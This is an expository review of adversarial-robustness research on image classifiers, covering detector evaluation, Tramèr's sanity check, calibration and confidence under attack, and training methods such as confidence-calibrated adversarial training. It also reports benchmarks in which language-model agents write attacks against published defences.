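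The usual fault was testing a detector on a fixed set of adversarial images that were made without taking the detector into account. Tramèr considers this the main reason for the implausible results he found. The 2017 review did include attackers who were unaware of the detector, but only to show that some detectors failed even against them. Its authors later regretted not making this clear, because other researchers had cited it to justify testing against such weak attackers.

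Researchers also rarely test existing defences again. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper set out to do this for every ten that proposed a defence. A detector may therefore remain unbroken only because nobody else has attacked it.

### Using a slow classifier as a sanity check

Tramèr's proof can be used as a check without running any attack. It shows that a classifier that is right or abstains on every image within distance ε can be turned into a very slow one that always answers and is right on every image within ε/2. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

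The proof covers any classifier that returns either a label or a rejection, however it decides to reject, so it applies to a classifier that rejects images when its confidence is below τ. A tester can therefore apply the check to any result for thresholded robust error, after adjusting for a difference in how errors are counted. Tramèr also counts a clean image as an error if the classifier rejects it, whereas thresholded robust error leaves out images that the classifier rejects both before and after the attack.

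To apply the check, the tester compares the claim at ε with the best accuracy that anyone has achieved at ε/2 without abstaining. Many papers on detectors don't report a robust error, so Tramèr adds up the possible failures:

robust error ≤ missed attacks + false alarms + ordinary errors on clean images

For their CIFAR-10 detector, Raghuram and colleagues reported at most 19% missed attacks and 20% false alarms at an ℓ2 budget of 4.0, with 5% ordinary errors. These rates add up to a robust error of at most 44%, which implies a slow classifier with at least 56% accuracy at a budget of 2.0. The best known classifier reached 10%. The sum may count some images twice, so the paper's claim could be even stronger.

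The Mahalanobis-distance detector, published by Lee and colleagues in 2018, was one of the 12 detectors, out of 14, that failed Tramèr's check. Its published results implied an accuracy of at least 81% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255, when the best known figure was 59%. Tests by Stutz and colleagues showed that the suspicion was justified. At a budget of 0.03, which is less than 8/255, they measured a thresholded robust error of 94.1%, even though they used only PGD and PGD-Conf, neither of which targets the detector's score.

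Their own network passes the check easily. Its thresholded robust error on CIFAR-10 was 68.4% at 0.03, so the implied slow classifier is right on less than a third of images at 0.015. This is well below the accuracy of about 79% that ordinary classifiers reach at roughly that budget.

One objection to the check is that the implied classifier is slow, and high robustness might be easy with unlimited computation. Tramèr can't rule this out but thinks it unlikely. Adversarially trained networks can already classify all their CIFAR-10 training images correctly under attack, so they seem to lack data rather than computation. Results with mathematical proofs of robustness also fit the theory. The best proven accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 39% at 4/255 for a classifier that always answers and 37% at 8/255 for one that can abstain.

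The check catches only implausibly good results. If a network's real error at 8/255 is 70%, a weak attack could still give a measured error of 25%. The implied accuracy at 4/255 would then be about 75%, which is plausible enough to pass the check.

### Automating the checks

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports that in 2020 Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack's fixed set of attacks on 49 published defences. Accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but one case. It was lower by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight.

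A fixed suite can still miss mistakes. Cinà and colleagues compared more than 100 attack implementations in *AttackBench* and found that only a few outperformed the rest. They advise testing new defences with attacks other than the usual ones. *SDM* (2026) presents a white-box attack that has higher success rates than existing attacks while using a similar amount of computation.

Talluri's program screens a network for masked gradients before it runs any attack that requires a lot of computation. It was right for 92% of the configurations it flagged. That figure doesn't show how many masked networks the program missed, which matters more to a tester who wants to rely on a clean result. The program is the work of a single independent researcher, and its tests cover networks on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard rather than classifiers that abstain.

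Language models can also write a new attack for each defence. In *ARMOR* (2026), language models choose, combine and tune three existing image attacks during the search. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether a language model, given a defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, can produce altered images that defeat the defence on its own. The benchmark contains 51 defence implementations from research papers and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An attack succeeds if it cuts the classifier's accuracy to below half its accuracy on clean images.

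The agent gets the classifier running, makes it differentiable, tries a single gradient step and then extends this to PGD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed these four steps for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 research defences, respectively. Most failures at the second step came from components without a usable gradient. When a defence's gradients pointed in a useless direction, the model never found the remedy. None of the models tested could break any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that version doesn't contain.

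Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) added newer results in the conference version of the paper:

| Attacker | Simplified defences broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Models have since become much better at long programming tasks, so a current one would probably score higher.

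An agent is already cheap enough to include in a test. In the original experiments, attacking one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74. If the agent succeeds, the tester can confirm the result by running the classifier on the altered images and checking that the changes are within the perturbation budget. If it fails, the tester has learned little, since even the best ensemble failed on 63% of the research defences. The benchmark counts a wrong label as a success at any confidence, so a tester would have to instruct the agent to find mistakes above the confidence threshold.

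## What the tests have found in standard, adversarially trained and vision-language models

Adversarial training makes a classifier harder to fool and less confident. Lower confidence is easy to mistake for better calibration, especially in some of the published results.

### Seventy-one pairs of classifiers

Grabinski and colleagues compared each of 71 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with a normally trained network of the same architecture. Of these pairs, 49 were for CIFAR-10, 17 for CIFAR-100 and five for ImageNet. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the normally trained networks were 76% to 96% accurate and the adversarially trained ones 80% to 92%. Under AutoAttack, every normally trained network fell to 0%, while the adversarially trained ones were still 41% to 67% accurate. The comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of adversarial training, because some of the adversarially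 trained networks had extra training images that their counterparts lacked.

Grabinski and colleagues recorded each network's confidence on clean images, images altered by projected gradient descent (PGD) and images altered by the Square Attack. Under PGD, the normally trained CIFAR-10 networks were on average more confident in their wrong labels than in their right ones. The adversarially trained networks made fewer mistakes and were less confident in them.

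The table shows how well confidence separated right labels from wrong ones for two CIFAR-10 architectures. The numbers are areas under the ROC curve, so 0.5 is chance.

| Architecture | Training | Clean | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | Normal | 0.896 | 0.094 | 0.835 |
| PreActResNet-18 | Adversarial | 0.852 | 0.959 | 0.973 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Normal | 0.933 | 0.278 | 0.908 |
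| WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial | 0.885 | 0.964 | 0.982 |

An area of 0.094 means that a randomly chosen wrong label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen right one about 91% of the time. A confidence threshold would then do harm, because it would reject the right labels first.

PGD probably causes this reversal because it keeps raising the loss after the label has flipped. A mislabelled image therefore ends up far beyond the decision boundary, with high confidence in the wrong class, while an image that is still correctly labelled has usually been pushed almost to the boundary, where confidence is low. In an adversarially trained network, the same budget moves the image a shorter distance, so many flipped images stay close to the boundary.

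On clean images, confidence separated correct labels from wrong ones slightly better in the normally trained networks. Someone who never faces an attacker would therefore lose both accuracy and some of the usefulness of confidence by switching to adversarial training. On artificially corrupted images, the adversarially trained networks were much less overconfident, and their confidence separated correct labels from wrong ones better on average. It did so less well than in the normally trained networks when the corruption changed colours or tones, as fog, brightness, contrast and saturation do.

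Architecture also seemed to matter. An adversarially trained PreActResNet-18 that filters out high frequencies before shrinking its internal image reached an area of 0.983 under PGD. A WideResNet-28-10 with learnable activation functions instead of the usual ReLU reached 0.976. Both scores are slightly higher than those of the adversarially trained networks in the table, but the training recipes differed too. Only one model on the leaderboard used anything other than ReLU, which Grabinski and colleagues call a sparse basis for conclusions.

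### Whether the advantage disappears on unfamiliar attacks

Most adversarial training uses PGD or a similar attack, so a test with PGD resembles the training. Grabinski and colleagues chose the Square Attack because none of the networks had been trained on it. Under this attack, confidence distinguished wrong labels from correct ones almost as well after normal training as after adversarial training, averaged over all the CIFAR networks. They conclude that adversarially trained networks overfit to the kind of attack used in their training.

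The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because their Square Attack was weak on the CIFAR images. In the workshop version of the paper, Grabinski and colleagues show normally trained CIFAR-10 networks keeping roughly 65% to 80% accuracy under it, although AutoAttack leaves the same networks with none. On ImageNet, where the Square Attack did real damage, adversarial training helped a great deal. These are accuracies in per cent at a budget of 4/255:

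| ImageNet network | Training | Clean | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Normal | 76.1 | 0.0 | 11.5 |
| ResNet-50, Salman and colleagues | Adversarial | 63.9 | 42.2 | 56.6 |
| WideResNet-50-2, Salman and colleagues | Adversarial | 68.4 | 44.8 | 61.3 |

The Square Attack in this study also stopped as soon as the label flipped, which leaves wrong labels at low confidence. The normally trained networks may have looked good for that reason alone. One could test this by repeating the comparison with Stutz and colleagues' adapted Square Attack, which keeps raising the probability of the most likely wrong class.

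Even with the weak attack, the adversarially trained networks in the first table had areas of 0.97 and 0.98, compared with 0.83 and 0.91 for the others. It seems safer to conclude that the adversarially trained networks' advantage was smaller under the Square Attack than under PGD, and that this experiment doesn't show how much of the difference comes from overfitting.

### A calibration error that does not fit

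Grabinski and colleagues also report the average expected calibration error (ECE) of their CIFAR-10 networks:

| Training | Clean | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.674 | 0.681 | 0.664 |
| Adversarial | 0.189 | 0.269 | 0.213 |

The first column suggests that adversarial training makes a classifier far better calibrated on ordinary photographs, but Emde and colleagues found the opposite. Their normally trained CIFAR-10 network had a calibration error of 3.06% on clean images, and their adversarially trained one had 20.69%. The two papers report similar errors for adversarially trained networks (0.19 and 0.21), but their errors for normally trained networks differ by a factor of 22.

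The figure of 0.674 can't be an ordinary ECE for the networks that Grabinski and colleagues describe. The ECE is at most the average gap between outcome and confidence on single images. With accuracy q, mean confidence r on right labels and mean confidence o on wrong ones, that gives

ECE ≤ q × (1 − r) + (1 − q) × o

The normally trained CIFAR-10 networks averaged about 0.92 accuracy. At that accuracy, an ECE of 0.67 would require r to be at most 0.36, even if o were 1. But Grabinski and colleagues report that these networks were highly confident in all their predictions, right and wrong.

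The three figures in the first row are also suspiciously similar. Accuracy fell from 92% on clean images to between 4% and 18% under PGD. If confidence stays high while accuracy falls that far, the ECE should jump. The PGD figure is believable by itself, since an accuracy of 0.10 and a mean confidence of 0.78 would give an ECE of 0.68, but the other two figures are not believable.

One possible cause is a mix-up between the ECE and the mean confidence on wrong labels, which would depend much less on accuracy. The paper's text describes an appendix chart as showing a fall in overconfidence, but the chart's caption calls the same bars ECE. However, a mix-up would not explain the second row, where 0.189 agrees well with calibration errors other researchers have measured.

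Another possible explanation is the definition of ECE. The paper gives a general formula that raises each gap to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. The ordinary ECE has p = 1, and a larger p gives more weight to the largest gaps. Because no gap exceeds 1, the result can't be larger than the p-th root of the ordinary ECE. For an ordinary ECE of 0.03, the limit is 0.17 when p is 2, and p would have to be about 9 to allow 0.67, which seems an unlikely choice.

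The appendix repeats the errors for each network, but that doesn't settle whether the 0.674 is correct. Grabinski and colleagues have released both sets of networks, so anyone can recompute it. Until someone does, the figure should not count as evidence that adversarial training improves calibration.

Their CIFAR-100 results don't support that claim either. On clean images, the mean ECE was 0.308 after normal training and 0.296 after adversarial training, a difference much smaller than the spread between networks. Under PGD, the means were 0.216 and 0.231, so the normally trained networks had slightly lower calibration error. But those networks were wrong about nine times in ten, and Grabinski and colleagues acknowledge that the ECE is close to meaningless at such low accuracy.

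The finding about overconfidence still holds because it is based on the mean confidence in wrong labels, which the doubtful figure does not affect. Elsewhere in the paper, Grabinski and colleagues correctly conclude that adversarially trained networks are consistently less overconfident but not always better calibrated, especially on clean data.

A classifier can be less overconfident than another and still have a higher expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose classifiers X and Y both label 90 of 100 photographs correctly. X gives its right labels a confidence of 0.95 and its wrong ones 0.70, while Y gives its right labels 0.70 and its wrong ones 0.45. Y is less overconfident, as measured by mean confidence on wrong labels. But its ECE is 0.315, compared with 0.115 for X, because its confidence in its right labels is far too low.

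A user could correct much of Y's underconfidence by choosing a temperature below 1, but this would also raise its confidence in wrong labels. Part of the advantage in overconfidence therefore depends on a setting that anyone can change after training. A user with a threshold needs wrong labels to rank below right ones in confidence, and the areas of 0.96 under PGD are better evidence of this than either the ECE or the level of confidence.

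### Why adversarial training lowers confidence

*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* offers an explanation, and its measurements confirm the underconfidence. The study covers 15 CIFAR-10 and eight ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench, all adversarially trained. It uses a signed version of the ECE, in which gaps in opposite directions cancel. A positive value means that accuracy exceeds confidence. (The printed formula has the signs the other way round, but the text and the reliability diagrams make the intended meaning clear.)

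On clean images, 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 classifiers were underconfident. The signed errors averaged 0.19, close to the figures from Emde and Grabinski. One WideResNet-28-10 labelled 92% of images correctly but had a signed error of 0.32, so its mean confidence was only about 0.60. Seven of the eight ImageNet classifiers were also underconfident, with errors of up to 0.19.

The explanation uses a simplified case with two classes. Suppose that an image truly belongs to class A with probability z, and that the classifier gives A a probability α. An attacker can lower the probability of whichever class is correct by β. If the answer is A, the classifier's loss after the attack is −ln(α − β), and if it is B, the loss is −ln(1 − α − β). The expected loss is therefore

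−z × ln(α − β) − (1 − z) × ln(1 − α − β)

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives the best value:

α = z − β × (2z − 1)

Without an attacker, β is 0 and the best report is the true probability z. If z is 0.9 and β is 0.2, the best report is 0.74, because the training loss now depends on the probabilities after the attack. The attack leaves the correct answer with a probability of 0.54 if it is A and 0.06 if it is B, a ratio of 9 to 1 that matches the true probabilities. A model that fits the attacked images correctly is therefore underconfident on the clean image.

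The argument assumes unlimited data, a training process that reaches equilibrium and an attacker who can shift the probability by the same amount whatever the classifier reports. Real networks don't quite meet any of these assumptions, and the study describes its theory as a compass rather than a final account. But the theory correctly predicts the direction of the error in nearly every network tested, and it implies that the underconfidence comes from the training objective rather than from a fault in one particular training recipe.

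### Attacks on the confidence of adversarially trained networks

The same study makes a larger claim, that defending against label flips also "guarantees a more secure, trustworthy uncertainty estimate", with no need for a separate defence. Emde and colleagues, on the other hand, attacked the confidence of adversarially trained networks and succeeded. The measurements in the two papers turn out to be almost the same. On CIFAR-10, both used a budget of 8/255:

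| Attack | Mean signed error, 15 networks | Calibration error, network of Emde and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Lower the confidence | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Raise the confidence | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The attacks changed the average confidence by about 0.1 in either direction. This is a modest change compared with what Emde and colleagues and others achieved on normally trained networks, so adversarial training does make confidence harder to move. But a classifier's confidence is hardly trustworthy when its calibration error starts at 0.19 and an attack can raise it to 0.28. An attack that raises the confidence brings it closer to the accuracy, so calibration improves even though wrong labels gain confidence along with right ones.

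The results on ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, depend on the network. The table shows mean signed errors, with negative values for overconfidence.

| Networks | Clean | Confidence lowered | Confidence raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older ResNets | 0.06 | 0.18 | −0.19 |
| Four newer networks (Swin and ConvNeXt) | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

The attack made all four older networks overconfident. A ResNet-50 with 56% accuracy reached a signed error of −0.28, so its mean confidence must have been about 0.84. The newer networks ended with signed errors near zero, partly because the attack shifted them less and partly because they started out much more underconfident. Correcting that initial underconfidence with temperature scaling would remove their margin against overconfidence.

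The study's theoretical case for protection is that an attacker who wants the greatest uncertainty must bring an image to the decision boundary, and a network that resists label flips prevents this. This case also has a gap, because resisting a flip guarantees only that the right class still ranks first. With two classes, confidence could fall from 0.95 to 0.51 without a flip, and any sensible threshold would then reject a right label. For attacks that raise confidence, the study's only argument is that a network that starts out less confident is harder to push to a given level.

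### How far an attacker can move the uncertainty

To compare classifiers, the study measures how wide a range of uncertainty an attacker can reach on each image. It uses the entropy of the probabilities,

H = −Σₖ pₖ × ln pₖ

which is 0 when one class has all the probability and ln K when all K classes are equal. Two PGD searches of 150 steps look for the lowest and highest entropy within the budget. The difference between them is the uncertainty span, and a smaller average span means a more stable network.

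The average spans ran from 0.15 to 0.92 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.35 to 2.27 on ImageNet. The scales differ because the maximum entropy is 2.30 with CIFAR-10's ten classes and 6.91 with ImageNet's thousand. The least stable network covered 40% of the scale on CIFAR-10 and 33% on ImageNet, so the larger spans on ImageNet don't mean that its networks were more fragile.

Resistance to label flips was a poor guide to the span. Three of the CIFAR-10 networks show why:

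| Network | Accuracy under label attacks | Uncertainty span | Signed error on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 built as a neural ODE | 64.2% | 0.149 | −0.01 |
| ResNet-18 with strong data augmentation | 52.5% | 0.335 | 0.39 |
| WideResNet-28-10 trained on boundary dynamics | 63.9% | 0.920 | 0.15 |

The neural ODE, a network that treats its layers as one continuous process, has the smallest span and looks perfectly calibrated, but this result is probably misleading. Both entropy searches rely on gradients, which networks of this type are known to mask, and the attack meant to lower confidence left the signed error unchanged. The study marks the figure as unreliable and suggests trying images made on another network.

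The ResNet-18 ranks second, although only two of the 15 networks have lower accuracy under label attacks. Its mean confidence on clean images was only about 0.47, which left little room for attacks to lower it. A classifier that gave every class the same probability on every image would have a span of zero but be useless. The span therefore needs to be read with the clean calibration error and the ranking of right and wrong labels.

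The third network resists label flips about as well as the neural ODE appears to, but an attacker can change its entropy more than that of any other CIFAR-10 network in the study. A high rank on the RobustBench leaderboard would not have indicated this.

The journal version of *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, published in October 2025, adds a network that assigns a class to every pixel of an image. The classifiers are still the same kind of public RobustBench models, so these results describe networks that are now several years old.

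### Photographs of unfamiliar things

A CIFAR-10 classifier should be uncertain about an object outside its ten classes, because none of its possible answers is right. The uncertainty study mixed 8,000 CIFAR-10 test images with 800 outliers and tested whether entropy could be used to distinguish them. The outliers were MNIST digits in one experiment and photographs from ten CIFAR-100 classes that the classifiers had not been trained on in the other. The attacker changed only the outliers, to make the classifier more certain about them.

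These are the areas under the ROC curve for three WideResNets, before and after an attack with a budget of 8/255:

| Network | New classes, before | New classes, after | Digits, before | Digits, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with generated images | 0.830 | 0.676 | 0.777 | 0.745 |
| Trained with extra images and image mixing | 0.818 | 0.642 | 0.724 | 0.635 |
| Trained on boundary dynamics | 0.840 | 0.348 | 0.943 | 0.914 |

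The last network had the best results of the three before the attack. After the attack, it usually assigned higher confidence to photographs of unknown classes than to photographs of known ones. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the ordinary images, the share of unknown-class photographs it accepted rose from 70% to 100%. A test with digits alone would not have shown this, because the score on digits barely changed.

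According to the study, the other networks did not break down completely, whereas undefended ones do even with small budgets. But the first two networks already did poorly before any attack, accepting 51% and 59% of the photographs from new classes at the same threshold.

### Images that are easy to attack

The results so far compare whole networks, but Qin and colleagues asked which images had unreliable confidences within a single, normally trained network. They used a ResNet-29 for CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-101 for ImageNet, with accuracies on clean images of 91.4%, 79.2% and 77.7%, respectively.

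For every test image, Qin and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack to find the smallest change that flips the predicted label. They sorted the images by the size of that change and divided them into ten equal groups. Accuracy and confidence both rose from the group that was easiest to attack to the hardest. Confidence was above accuracy in every group, and the gap was generally widest where images were easy to attack. On the images that were hardest to attack, the expected calibration error (ECE) was close to zero. The exception was ImageNet, where the model was fairly well calibrated on the easiest group too. They suggest that the larger training set may have reduced overfitting.

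When Qin and colleagues trained the same network five times, the predicted probabilities varied much more from run to run on easily attacked images than on images that were harder to attack.

This is likely because an image whose predicted class flips after a small change lies near the decision boundary, where a good classifier would be unsure but an overconfident network isn't unsure enough. This link holds between images within one network, but not between networks. Adversarially trained networks are harder to attack on nearly every image, yet their calibration on clean photographs is worse.

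Qin and colleagues turned the finding into a training method that softens the target labels, and softens them more for images that are easier to attack. Ordinary training asks for a probability of 1 for the correct class. Label smoothing with strength s asks for

1 − s + s/K

for the correct class and s/K for each of the others, where K is the number of classes. The method, called AR-AdaLS, works as follows:

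1. Attack every training image on an ordinary network and sort the images into groups by the size of the change needed.
2. Start with a target of 1 for the correct class in every group.
3. After each round of training, measure confidence and accuracy in the matching groups of a separate validation set.
4. Lower a group's target by a fixed fraction of the amount by which confidence exceeds accuracy, or raise it if accuracy is higher, but never above 1.

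Suppose the easiest group of CIFAR-10 validation images has a confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.65, and the fraction is 0.1. The target falls by 0.1 × (0.80 − 0.65) = 0.015, from 1 to 0.985, and the remaining 0.015 is divided among the nine other classes. If the network is still overconfident after the next round, the target falls again.

A large network ends up nearly 100% confident on almost all of its training images, so grouping them by confidence, though simpler, would not work. The attack still finds differences between the images. Running it once in advance was good enough, so it didn't need to be repeated during training, and the finished classifier is as fast as before.

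Qin and colleagues report that their method improved calibration more than ordinary label smoothing on all three collections, particularly on artificially corrupted images, and that applying it to an ensemble improved calibration further. The method uses attacks to correct miscalibration, but they tested it only on clean and corrupted images, so the results do not show that it makes a network more resistant to attacks. It also corrects only overconfidence. If a network is underconfident, as Hekler and colleagues found for some newer ImageNet models, the rule has no effect because the targets it would raise are already at their limit of 1.

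### Vision-language models

Khanmohammadi and colleagues attacked vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and the effect was similar to that of PGD on normally trained CIFAR networks. The median area under the ROC curve fell to 0.09 or less, about the same as for the PreActResNet-18 under PGD, although no answer changed. The vision-language models were larger and much more broadly trained than the CIFAR networks, but their confidence was evidently no harder to reverse.

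CLIP matches images to captions, so its confidence depends on the captions the user supplies. To classify a photograph, the user computes its similarity to a caption for each class, multiplies the similarities by a fixed factor (about 100 in the original models), and applies softmax. If a photograph has a similarity of 0.30 to "a photo of a cat" and 0.25 to "a photo of a dog", the logits differ by 5 and the confidence in "cat" is 0.993. Adding a third caption, "a photo of a kitten", with a similarity of 0.30 would lower the confidence in "cat" to just under 0.50. A tester therefore has to choose the captions before setting the threshold and use the same ones for every attack.

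The large factor also makes confident mistakes easy to produce. An attacker only has to shift the difference between the two similarities by 0.10 to make the model label the cat a "dog" with a confidence of 0.993. Salvatore and colleagues raised the similarity between noise and a caption to 0.6. If that caption competed with 999 others, each with a similarity of 0.25, the model's confidence in it would be within one billionth of 1.

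Models that write text can also state a confidence in words, such as "90% sure". The 99% rule works for these stated confidences, but it can give a very lenient threshold if the model uses only a few round values. Suppose that 98 of 100 right answers come with "95%" and the other two with "80%". A threshold of 95% would reject too many right answers, so the tester has to set it at 80%. An attacker can then get a wrong answer accepted by making the model state 80% instead of its usual 95%. The attack should target the stated number, because raising the probability of the words in the answer may not change the number that follows them.

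## Training methods and proven bounds that keep confidence reliable under attack

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give the correct label with full confidence on every altered image within the perturbation budget ε. Stutz and colleagues suspect that this is why its robustness doesn't extend to larger changes, where high confidence in the original label makes little sense. Their alternative, confidence-calibrated adversarial training, teaches the network to be less confident as the change grows, so that a confidence threshold can reject altered images.

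### A training target that fades with distance

Half of each training batch consists of clean images with their usual labels. For the other half, the program runs PGD-Conf for 40 steps to find a change δ that makes a wrong class as probable as possible. It then computes a weight

λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞ / ε))^ρ, with ρ = 10

and trains the network to give the correct class a probability of λ + (1 − λ)/K and every other class (1 − λ)/K. With ten classes, the targets are:

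| Size of the change | λ | Correct class | Each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ε/100 | 0.904 | 0.914 | 0.010 |
| ε/10 | 0.349 | 0.414 | 0.065 |
| ε/2 | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.100 |
| ε or more | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The target falls very quickly as the change to the image grows. On CIFAR-10, where the budget ε was 0.03, a tenth of that is less than one step of an 8-bit colour value. On MNIST, where ε was 0.3, a change of 0.02 lowers the target to 0.55. This is probably why Chen and colleagues could make such a network abstain on almost every digit with changes of 0.02 or less.

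The method also reduces clean accuracy less than ordinary adversarial training does. Stutz and colleagues explain why using two images of different classes that lie exactly ε apart. In ordinary adversarial training, the attack can turn each image into the other while keeping the old label. The network is then trained on both labels for both images and can learn only the more common one. In the new method, the altered copy has equal target probabilities, so only the clean labels favour one class over the other, and the network can get both images right. On CIFAR-10, clean error before any thresholding was 10.1% with the new method, 16.6% with ordinary adversarial training and 8.3% with normal training.

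### Results on familiar and unfamiliar attacks

The table compares the method with ordinary adversarial training that also used half clean images. Training used only ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.03 for both networks. The figures are thresholded robust errors in per cent, except in the last row, which gives the share of distal images (noise with a small adversarial change) that the network accepted.

| Attack | SVHN, ordinary | SVHN, new method | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, new method |
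|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.03 | 56.0 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| ℓ∞, 0.06 | 88.4 | 53.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| ℓ2, 2 | 99.4 | 29.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| Ten values changed freely | 73.6 | 3.5 | 74.4 | 23.0 |
| Three-pixel border changed freely | 33.6 | 3.7 | 78.7 | 66.1 |
| Distal images accepted | 86.3 | 0.0 | 75.0 | 0.0 |

On CIFAR-10, the method did slightly worse than ordinary adversarial training against the attack used to train both. TRADES, another form of adversarial training, reached 43.5% on that attack, though with a network about ten times as large. The new method's main advantage seems to be against attacks not used in training, especially the ℓ2 attack on SVHN.

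However, the measured ℓ2 errors must be too low. An SVHN or CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so changing each one by at most 0.03 gives an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.03 × √3,072, or about 1.66. The ℓ2 budget of 2 therefore permits every change that the ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 permits, and many more. The true ℓ2 error must then be at least about as high as the ℓ∞ error, but the measured ℓ2 errors were 29.0% on SVHN and 52.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with ℓ∞ errors of 39.1% and 68.4%. A larger budget can lower thresholded robust error slightly by getting a few more correct labels accepted, but not by this much. The ℓ2 search must have missed many confident mistakes. A tester can make the same comparison whenever one budget contains another.

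Chen and colleagues later attacked networks of this kind with a stronger search. They measured the share of images that a network labels correctly when clean and that the attack never makes it mislabel with enough confidence to be accepted. For the attack used in training, the stronger search reduced this share from 64.1% to 45.3% on SVHN and from 43.7% to 27.7% on CIFAR-10. For an attack not used in training, the share fell from 62.3% to 9.1% on SVHN and from 38.2% to 8.8% on CIFAR-10, so most of the apparent protection against such attacks had come from weak testing.

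Pang and colleagues point out that the fading target controls the probability of the correct class, but a user sees only the highest probability. When the network mislabels an image, the highest probability belongs to a wrong class and may not fall as intended. They propose training an extra output that corrects the reported confidence towards the probability of the correct class, and they note that this can be combined with the fading target.

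### Rejecting images near the decision boundary

Chen and colleagues use a different rule for abstaining, which doesn't rely on confidence. Start with a classifier that always answers, and let the new classifier abstain on any image that lies within a distance δε of the decision boundary, where δ is now a fraction between 0 and 1. Suppose that the new classifier must answer correctly for changes of up to αε and may abstain on larger ones, up to ε. For two classes, they prove that its error is at most the ordinary robust error of the original classifier at the budget

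ε′ = max( (α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε )

The two terms correspond to the two ways of failing:

- If the classifier abstains after a change of αε or less, the boundary is at most δε further on, so a change of (α + δ)ε can flip the original label.
- If it accepts a wrong label after a change of ε, that image is more than δε past the boundary. One can therefore move it back by δε towards the original image, and the label is still wrong at a distance of (1 − δ)ε.

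The best choice is δ = (1 − α)/2, which makes the two terms equal. With ε at 8/255 and α at 0.25, ε′ is 5/255, so a classifier robust to changes of 5/255 is enough. If every abstention under attack is harmless, α is 0 and ε′ is ε/2, the same factor of two as in Tramèr's proof.

Nobody can compute the distance to a deep network's boundary exactly, so the practical version runs a short attack on each image and abstains if the label changes. Chen and colleagues combined this with adversarial training and scored the combination with a loss that also penalises abstaining when an image has changed only slightly. On CIFAR-10, the loss was at least 7.3% lower than with earlier methods. The extra attack makes every prediction slower, and a tester has to change the label and also get past the check.

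### Defences against attacks that keep the label

None of these methods was designed for attacks that change only the confidence. Obadinma and colleagues tested a range of defences against their black-box maximum miscalibration attack, which lowers the confidence of right labels and raises that of wrong ones. These are some of their results on CIFAR-100, with the expected calibration error (ECE) before and after the attack:

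| Defence | ResNet-50: accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | Transformer: accuracy | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.881 | 0.052 | 0.606 | 0.935 | 0.064 | 0.616 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.880 | 0.034 | 0.643 | 0.938 | 0.014 | 0.568 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0.790 | 0.035 | 0.431 | 0.886 | 0.066 | 0.519 |
| Training on calibration attacks | 0.842 | 0.048 | 0.504 | 0.922 | 0.026 | 0.537 |
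| AAA | 0.880 | 0.038 | 0.225 | 0.938 | 0.106 | 0.200 |
| Compression scaling | 0.880 | 0.051 | 0.218 | 0.938 | 0.044 | 0.137 |

Temperature scaling improved calibration on clean images but gave almost no protection against the attack, because one temperature cannot undo changes in confidence that go in opposite directions. Three of the strongest networks on the RobustBench leaderboard had calibration errors of 0.209 to 0.248 after the attack, but their errors were already between 0.137 and 0.190 before it, and they labelled only 62% to 69% of the images correctly.

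Training on calibration attacks replaces each training batch with images altered to raise or lower the classifier's confidence without changing its predicted label. It worked less well than ordinary adversarial training but reduced accuracy less. One reason for the disappointing result may be that the training used the white-box version of the attacks, which was mostly weaker than the black-box version used in the test.

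AAA ("Adversarial Attack on Attackers") adjusts a network's output scores to mislead attackers who use them to search for adversarial images. The network itself stays as vulnerable as before, so an attacker who has the weights could bypass the adjustment and run the search on the network directly. AAA's low error here is therefore weak evidence that it protects against white-box attacks.

An ensemble may also look safer than it is. Obadinma and colleagues averaged the predictions of the ResNet-50 and the transformer, then tested this ensemble on images made to lower the transformer's confidence. Its ECE rose only from 0.028 to 0.091, but its mean confidence fell from 0.920 to 0.708. An attack on the whole ensemble would probably do more damage, since these images targeted only the transformer.

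### What compression scaling does to wrong labels

Compression scaling had the lowest ECE after the attack in five of the six combinations of network and image collection. It rests on the assumption that an accurate classifier should usually be confident, so an attack does most of its harm by lowering confidence. The program divides the confidence scale into equal bins and maps each one to a narrower bin higher up. If p is the original confidence in a bin that starts at a and has width w, and the new bin starts at a′ and has width w′, the new confidence is

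p′ = a′ + (p − a) × w′/w

For example, if the bin from 0.4 to 0.6 maps to the range from 0.88 to 0.92, a confidence of 0.5 becomes 0.90. For each image, the program finds the temperature that produces the new value, so the label stays the same.

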